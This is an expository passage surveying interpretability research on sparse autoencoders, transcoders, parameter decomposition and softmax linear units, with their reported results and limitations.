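The encoder's read vectors can differ from the dictionary's directions. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar directions learned read vectors that are further apart than those directions, which helps the SAE distinguish related features.

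Another common problem is that many latents stop firing during training. A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, and it gets no signal that could revive it. Bricken and colleagues restarted these dead latents by a procedure they called resampling:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, they identified every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
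2. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs. For each dead latent they then picked one input, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
3. They pointed the latent's direction at that input. They gave it a read vector along the same line, with a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set its bias to zero.
4. They reset the optimiser's stored information about the weights they had changed.

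Restarted latents therefore begin where the dictionary performs worst. Their short read vectors make them fire only weakly at first, so they disturb the rest of the SAE less.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents:

f = TopK(Wₑ(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. This removes the penalty that causes shrinkage and lets researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. In tests, TopK also gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at the same sparsity. However, a simple input gets as many active latents as a complicated one. Batch TopK relaxes this by sharing the limit across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU instead learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets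 any value below it to zero.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died if they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting each read vector along its latent's own direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones fail to reconstruct.

### The experiment of 2023

Bricken and colleagues tested SAEs on a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They recorded the layer's activations after the ReLU and trained SAEs on 8 billion of these vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

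One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Arabic accounts for 25% of the tokens that activate the latent weakly and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron matches this latent, whose direction has sizeable components along at least 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random seed, and its dictionary contained a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

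To compare typical units, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each unit's activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a rater sees only the inputs that activate them most. He gave each of 412 activation ranges a score out of 14, based on whether he could find an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the unit's effect on the next token. The median score was 12 for the latents' ranges and 0 for the neurons' ranges, so he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

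The gap is very large, but it comes from a small sample scored by one rater, who was also an author. In a second test, the language model Claude was given a description of a unit and had to predict whether the unit makes a particular next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, when guessing would give 50%. This gap is smaller but still clear. The SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the rest of the model uses them, so agreement between a latent's description and its effect on the output is evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses.

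As a control, the researchers also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting model. Many of the SAE's latents fired on a single token, such as "file", so single-token latents are weak evidence of what a model has learned. The researchers could not interpret most of the other latents, unlike those from the trained model.

The experiment also bears on the disagreement about whether dictionaries mostly copy neurons. In a commentary published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda describes repeating the work on another one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for only 4% of his latents, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% combined many neurons. At least in small models, this fits the shortage account better than the idea that dictionaries mostly copy neurons. It doesn't rule out finer divisions of the neurons' meanings, and larger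 dictionaries did split some latents into more specific ones.

### Predicting a layer's output from its input

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. Suppose one latent comes before an MLP layer and another comes after it. The first affects the second through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect changes from one input to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an earlier latent for Polish surnames that makes a later latent fire. A test on one input can show that this happens for that input, but not whether English surnames would also make the later latent fire, or whether Polish ones always do.

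They addressed this by training transcoders, which work from the input x of an MLP layer:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

ŷ = W_d z + b_d

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

These equations are nearly the same as an SAE's, but the target is MLP(x) instead of x, so the transcoder has to carry out the layer's computation as well as separate its features. Suppose a layer produces a certain output only when features A and B are both present. An SAE trained on the layer's output needs a latent that represents that output. An SAE trained on the input can represent A and B with separate latents, without representing the combination. A transcoder has to compute the combination, for example with a latent whose activation is ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of the two features. If each strength is either 0 or 1, this latent fires only when both features are present.

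This makes connections between layers much easier to follow. If no attention layer carries the signal to another token, an earlier latent's contribution to a later one is

(activation of the earlier latent) × (its write vector · the later latent's read vector)

Only the first factor depends on the input, so the second describes the connection in general. The same calculation can measure how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a latent. Using the weights alone, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens for one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent detects mainly Polish surnames.

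They also compared 50 transcoder latents with 50 latents from an SAE trained on the same layer's input, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. That difference is too small to favour either method, but the similar results suggest that transcoders follow the layer's computation without being harder to interpret. Of the latents they could interpret, 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 from the transcoder.

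Some of what an MLP layer does is close to linear. A skip transcoder handles this part by adding a linear term, W_skip x, to its prediction, so the latents only have to account for the rest. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained a skip transcoder for each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*.

Ordinary transcoders treat each layer separately, so if several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, each transcoder may need its own latent for it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to avoid this repetition. Each latent reads from the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer l is

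ŷₗ = Σₖ Wₖ→ₗ aₖ

where the sum covers every layer k up to and including l, aₖ contains the activations of the latents that read at layer k, and Wₖ→ₗ contains their write vectors for layer l. Training fits all the layers together, and the resulting circuits are shorter. The cost is that the number of write matrices grows with the square of the number of layers.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to replace all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts for which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text may be higher.

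A transcoder that predicts every output correctly may still compute those outputs differently from the layers it replaces, because its loss measures only the outputs and the sparsity. Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps, because a latent can write directly to a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings were known, that they can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same answers. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

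### How far the method has scaled

Within a year of the 512-neuron experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers outside the leading labs can now use dictionaries that others have trained. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the SAEs have about a million latents. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models, with up to 128,000 latents per dictionary.

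The method also works on much larger open models, though usually with less complete coverage. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* presents two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in one night.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which ran the 2023 experiment, has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In the year before the update, it moved towards work that could improve AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons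 include the growing need for such investigations and the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of what they are doing.

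## Whether a dictionary resolves the overlap or hides it

A sparse dictionary leaves the network's neurons as polysemantic as before and only describes their activations as combinations of latents. Whether this resolves the overlap or hides it depends on three things that experiments can test: whether the network behaves the same when the dictionary's output replaces the real activations, whether the latents are units that the network itself uses, and whether each latent represents only one feature.

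Current dictionaries fall short on all three, but work from October 2026 suggests that many problems with latents arise because dictionaries are too small or allow too few latents to be active at once.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 0. But even a small error can do a lot of damage if the network relies on the missing part. A more direct test puts the reconstruction x̂ into the network in place of x, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the network predicts the next token. Papers often report the result as "loss recovered":

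loss recovered = (loss with x set to zero − loss with x̂) / (loss with x set to zero − original loss)

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of informal research notes, argues that the share of loss recovered makes dictionaries look much better than they are. The measure compares a dictionary with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which destroys the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. In an example from the discussion there, a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 13 with the stream set to zero and to 3 with an SAE inserted. The SAE therefore recovers 10 of the 11 points of added loss, or 91%, but a model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2.

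Real dictionaries show the same problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The smallest had only 768 latents, as many as the stream has dimensions, and still recovered 91.5% of the loss. The largest, with 98,304 latents, recovered 98.0%, although its squared error was less than half that of the smallest (1.14 compared with 2.72).

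Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage from inserting an SAE by how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. By his estimate, inserting a single SAE usually makes a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for the GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents. An SAE can do this much damage and still score high on loss recovered. If training with a tenth of the compute would raise a model's loss from 2 to 2.24, an SAE that caused the same rise would still recover 98% of the loss in the example above. These estimates are rough, because they extrapolate from scaling curves and Bushnaq found most papers' scores hard to convert. But they cover only one SAE at one layer, and studying a circuit usually means inserting several.

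Gao and colleagues, who trained the GPT-4 dictionary, consider its latents the important product rather than its reconstructions. They also caution against comparing the reconstruction errors of dictionaries of different sizes, since a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily. Bushnaq agrees that good reconstruction isn't enough, since a dictionary could achieve it by copying the neurons.

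Researchers can keep the network's behavior unchanged by adding the error, e = x − x̂, back to the reconstruction x̂, which restores the original activation x exactly. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, did this in their experiments. However, whatever information e carries remains unexplained.

Some of the error comes from using one dictionary for all kinds of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models. A single-domain SAE is useful to someone who only cares about that domain, but it doesn't describe the whole model.

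Even a perfect reconstruction would leave the interference in place. In the earlier triangle of three features with strengths a, b and c, a neuron that reads along the first direction receives a − b/2 − c/2. A diagram of the network in terms of clean latents therefore needs three connections to this neuron, two of which exist only because the directions overlap. In a real layer, thousands of features may each overlap slightly with a neuron's read vector. Leaving out all these weak connections makes the diagram easier to read but hides the interference.

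### Splitting, combining and absorbing

If latents are the network's own units, they shouldn't depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary should keep the features a smaller one found and add features the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they form a unique and complete set and can't be broken down further.

Early experiments gave reasons to doubt that a dictionary resolves the overlap. In the 2023 work on a one-layer model, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three latents in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It isn't necessarily a problem, since a reader may find either the general latent or the specific ones more useful.

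Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries more systematically with a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, they find the most similar direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity (the inner product of two directions of length 1).
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, they treat the latent as new and add it to the smaller SAE. This usually reduces the reconstruction error.
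3. If the similarity is above 0.7, the smaller SAE already represents much of the same information, and adding the latent would count it twice. They therefore remove the similar latents from the smaller SAE before inserting the larger SAE's versions.

The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of the new latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar directions in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29 and the larger one's was 2.52. The gap was narrower when the latent was inactive (2.70 and 2.23). So the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether, rather than just representing it more coarsely.

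Some latents in the larger SAEs also resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combined features the smaller SAE represented separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six latents can represent each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, the combined latent reduces the sum of activations from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network never uses "blue square" as a unit.

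The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in the original dictionary. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

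But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A network could also use "Einstein" as a single unit even if its direction is similar to those of "scientist" and "German". The result shows that many latents have interpretable parts, but not which level of description the network uses.

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome kind of error in latents that represent the first letter of a word, which they studied because it is easy to check whether such a latent fires when it should. In one SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, was 0.81. Yet it didn't fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word.

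Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information. When the researchers ablated latent 1085, the model became much worse at giving the first letter. The ablation had little effect if they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction beforehand. For "short", the specific latent was encoding the first letter in place of the general one, which the researchers call feature absorption.

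They reproduced this in a toy model with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only together with another, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The SAE's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became a sum of the two features' directions. This lowers the sparsity penalty by the same amount as the "blue square" latent does, and the reconstruction stays perfect.

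Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds that others had released, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Absorption makes latents unreliable detectors. Someone who looks only at the inputs on which latent 6510 fires would have no reason to suspect that it misses "short". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, identified first letters better than the best latents of any of the SAEs.

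### Good scores from random networks and random dictionaries

A latent can be easy to interpret and still represent nothing that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

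- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the very start of training
- a model in which they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors with which the stream starts)
- a control that used the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding

They measured automated interpretability on 100 latents from each SAE. In the version they used, a language model reads a description of the latent and judges whether highlighted tokens activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random networks differed more clearly in the smaller models, as they had in the one-layer experiment of 2023.

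The random networks score well because they still receive real text. A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and the random layers preserve enough of this regularity for an SAE to find latents that fire on single words, as in the 2023 test with shuffled weights. The control removes this regularity, which is why it scores so low.

Untrained networks also produce activations that are easy to reconstruct. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained about the same share of variance in trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70m. If the untrained model's activations had been pure noise, its SAEs could have explained only about 6% of the variance.

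Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between trained and random models. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract properties. In random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. So SAEs do find something in trained networks that random networks lack, but the usual scores don't measure it.

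Other interpretability methods also have this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It argues that many interpretability methods can similarly give plausible explanations of random networks, and that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives.

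In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the real network and made parts of the dictionary random instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random latent directions, so only the encoder could learn. The second had a fixed, random encoder, so apart from a threshold, the SAE couldn't learn which inputs should activate each latent. The third, called soft-frozen, started with random directions and could adjust them as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

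The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90, and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. It also matched the full SAE in a test of editing one attribute of a city, such as its country, without affecting others. In a test of whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a person's profession, even the version with fixed random directions matched the full SAE, both with an accuracy of 0.70. With so many latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

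However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent that starts at right angles to a feature can turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6. The versions with truly fixed parts did much worse on editing and on reconstruction, where they explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail. If a new kind of dictionary clearly beat these baselines, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

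### Latents that are themselves mixed

Nobody knows a real network's true features, so the best way to test whether SAEs recover true features is to make artificial activations from known ones. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, though SAEs of this kind explained about two-thirds of the variance.

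In a more realistic test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. This was a hard test, with 20 features sharing 100 dimensions, whereas the team's SAEs for Gemma typically used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. But it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct decently without finding the right features.

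Cui and colleagues prove that a sparse dictionary can recover features that are extremely sparse, and that this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, if the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features. When the features are less sparse, errors in their recovered strengths can even change which feature looks strongest.

Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two share one with opposite signs. The activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features mostly cancel. The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reproduce the vector exactly. But the squared error in the strengths is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and the first feature now looks strongest when it was the weakest. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features. In their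 experiments this made latents more monosemantic, but no weighting could recover the strengths in this example, since 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same vector as 0.2 and 0.

Features that often occur together cause a different problem, which remains even if their directions don't overlap. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse it with three quantities:

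- rate R: the average number of active latents
- distortion D: the mean squared reconstruction error
- polysemanticity P: the average over latents of 1 − c², where c is the latent's highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, with any true feature

A latent that points exactly along one feature contributes 0 to P, and one halfway between two features at right angles contributes 1/2.

Suppose features A and B are at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they are present. Both are present in 10% of inputs, only A in 1% and only B in another 1%. Three small dictionaries give these results:

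| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for A | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One latent halfway between A and B | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Separate latents for A and B | 0.22 | 0 |

If a dictionary has room for only one latent to represent two features that usually appear together, a latent that mixes them gives a much smaller error than a latent for just one of them. The mixed latent reconstructs the vector without error when both features are present, and makes an error only in the rare cases when one appears alone. Using a separate latent for each feature removes the remaining error but nearly doubles the number of active latents.

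For both monosemantic dictionaries, rate plus distortion equals 0.22, the average number of features present. Mencattini and colleagues prove that the sum equals this average for every monosemantic SAE in their simplified setting, where feature directions are at right angles and each feature is either present or absent. Representing a feature raises the rate by exactly as much as it lowers the distortion. A mixed latent can lower the distortion by more than it raises the rate, because it represents two features at once. So whenever mixing features gives the lowest error for a given number of active latents, a monosemantic SAE needs more active latents to match that error.

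They also prove, without these assumptions, that requiring lower polysemanticity cannot improve the best possible rate or distortion. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The more informative result is that the amount by which rate or distortion worsens depends on how often features occur together, and can be zero if they rarely do. In experiments with 20 artificial features in six dimensions, where the directions had to overlap, SAEs showed the same tradeoff.

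A valid measure of polysemanticity should also show the tradeoff in real SAEs, so the tradeoff can be used to test such measures. None of the widely used measures clearly passed this test on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. Automated interpretability scores, which take the most compute, did worse than much simpler measures.

### The case for larger dictionaries

The results so far suggest that latents depend heavily on the size and settings of the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may still be a single correct set of features, and that larger dictionaries can find more of it. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, which they call atoms, and that their directions are distinct enough to recover which atoms are present.

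If the inputs include a wide enough variety of combinations, this list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active latents, and a smaller dictionary can describe every vector exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K active latents. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents a word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and has to say something like "sidewalk-tree without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" describe more situations with less effort.

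Real dictionaries are much smaller than the full list and don't reconstruct perfectly. Peng and colleagues prove that they should still recover the commonest atoms. A dictionary with m latents recovers every atom whose frequency is at least a constant times

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

where pⱼ is the frequency of the jth most common atom. T(m) is therefore the combined frequency of the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. The proof requires that training gets close to the best possible loss, that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents, and that any two features sometimes occur apart. A second version covers features like "short" and "starts with S", where one always implies the other.

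The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the jth atom is proportional to 1/j², the number of atoms the dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its size. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. The theory also makes predictions that researchers can test without knowing the atoms, such as that features in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones.

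The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

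General features can seem to disappear as dictionaries grow. In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on at least 88% of the words starting with each of four pairs of letters, such as "ab" and "ap". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the best such latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words, because more specific latents fired on the others instead. This looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found. But in the largest SAE, the general latent fired on at least 93% of the words for each pair, and there were also separate latents for the pairs.

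Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that combine several atoms. A small dictionary has room for only one latent per family of related features, so that latent covers the whole family. A medium-sized dictionary has a latent for each specific feature, but each of these latents also includes the general feature. A large dictionary can represent the general and specific features separately. Increasing the dictionary size can also resolve polysemantic latents. One latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for these.

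This conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider dictionaries have more absorption. The number of active latents may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their largest. When they allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. So a wider dictionary may help only if more latents can also be active. This fits the tradeoff Mencattini and colleagues describe, in which separating features that occur together requires more active latents.

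The evidence for atoms is the strongest so far against the claim that latents are arbitrary, but it has important gaps. Peng and colleagues tested embedding models and suggest the residual stream as a next step. They found about 11,000 matching features between the largest dictionaries for the two models, but both models processed the same kinds of text. Latents for trade tariffs could appear in both dictionaries because texts about tariffs resemble each other, just as single-word latents appear in random networks. Repeating the experiment on untrained models would help show how much of the stability comes from what the models learned.

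Some types of dictionary are also less stable across random seeds than others. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Five common types with about 32 active latents scored between 0.64 and 0.86 on one measure of agreement between seeds, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. The type with the best reconstruction, which explained 98% of the variance, had the lowest agreement and 517 duplicated latents.

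### Decomposing the weights instead

Even if a unique dictionary exists for a layer's activations, the network may not use its entries as units. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which help describe a layer's statistics, from features of the model, which later computations use. Activations are transformed data, so they contain many patterns from the data that the network ignores. An SAE trained on the activations can't separate these patterns from the ones the network uses.

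The example of colours and shapes shows why this is hard to fix. The same activations could come from a network that uses colour and shape separately or from one that uses each combination as a unit. Changing the sparsity penalty might change which description the SAE learns, but the right description depends on how later layers use the activations.

Chughtai and Bushnaq also describe a layer that uses ten ReLU neurons to approximate x² for a single number x. The rest of the network uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs that approximates x². An SAE trained on the ten activations would probably find several other directions. If thousands of such computations overlapped in one layer, each of these directions could look interpretable because it would fire on related inputs, but its connections to the next layer would be messy.

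Bushnaq goes further and argues that a model's features may not form a dictionary. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where the dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, and others read the furriness direction to predict allergies. Both kinds of feature are real, but the activation vector equals the sum of the animal features and also equals the sum of the attribute features. Adding both sums gives a vector twice as long as the real one, so no dictionary can include all 1,050 features and give each its true strength.

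Peng and colleagues' uniqueness result doesn't rule this out. Under their theory, the dictionary would contain the animals, because only a few are present at a time, and leave out the attributes that other circuits use. One commenter objects that the animals in this example are only combinations of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq replies that special circuits for elephants would still be very hard to recognise in a diagram that contained only attributes.

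He and Chughtai suggest using more information about the network. Transcoders do this to some extent, since they predict a layer's output, but the two doubt that any published method handles all their examples. Parameter decomposition, a more radical approach, divides the weights into parts instead of the activations. If later layers read colour and shape separately, one part of their weights should read colour and another should read shape, whatever an SAE finds in the activations.

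*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for components that are faithful to the original network's weights and as simple as possible, with only a few needed to process any one input. Sparsity applies to the parts of the network that an input uses, not to the directions in its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the method took too much compute for practical use and was sensitive to its settings, and proposes a replacement designed to fix both problems. VPD belongs to the same family of methods.

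Goodfire, where these three researchers worked on the newer method, argues that activations mostly reveal the structure of the dataset, while the weights contain the computations. In later work, Goodfire also points out that an activation dictionary computes differently from the network it describes, so it is hard to predict from the dictionary how the network will behave on new kinds of input.

These arguments don't show that activation dictionaries must fail. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of its authors agrees that the case is "not a knockdown argument". Another commenter points out that researchers can't tell from the weights alone what a computation is about. The same weights could be safe in a classifier for one problem and dangerous in a classifier for another, so researchers would still have to study the inputs and activations.

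A decomposition of the weights might not be unique either. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote both parameter decomposition papers, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* that no decomposition of either kind is objectively right, because each divides something continuous into separate pieces. Breaking a network into more parts can make it easier to interpret, up to a point, but may also make the reconstruction worse.

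## Training networks in which few neurons fire at once

Dictionaries and weight decompositions both start from a trained network. The oldest way to change the network itself is to train it for activation sparsity, so that few neurons fire on each input. If a network can use only a few neurons at a time, it can't easily spread each feature over many of them, so its features should line up with single neurons.

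In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons to train networks in which few neurons fire at once. First, superposition appeared and disappeared abruptly in their small networks, which suggested that a change in training might remove it completely. Second, a network without superposition would be useful even if it performed badly, because researchers would know its features and could use them to check methods meant for ordinary networks. A year later, several of the same researchers gave up on the approach. It reappeared in October 2026 in a language model built for checking such methods.

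### The softmax linear unit

The first attempt on large language models came in June 2022, shortly before the toy models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. Transformers often use GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input. The team replaced it with softmax, which compares all the neurons in the layer:

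SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax fractions add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input gets most of the total. For example, suppose a layer has eight neurons and receives inputs from two features, each with Euclidean length 4. Feature A's input goes entirely to one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Feature B's is spread equally over four others, as (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2).

| Features present | Activation of A's neuron | Activation of each of B's neurons |
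|---|---|---|
| A only | 3.5 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.17 |

A feature with its own neuron keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread across several neurons loses most of it, especially when the other feature is also present.

Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With this change, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

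Three members of the team then rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from each ordinary one, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and spent one or two minutes deciding whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak firings, found a larger gap, about 60% to 20%.

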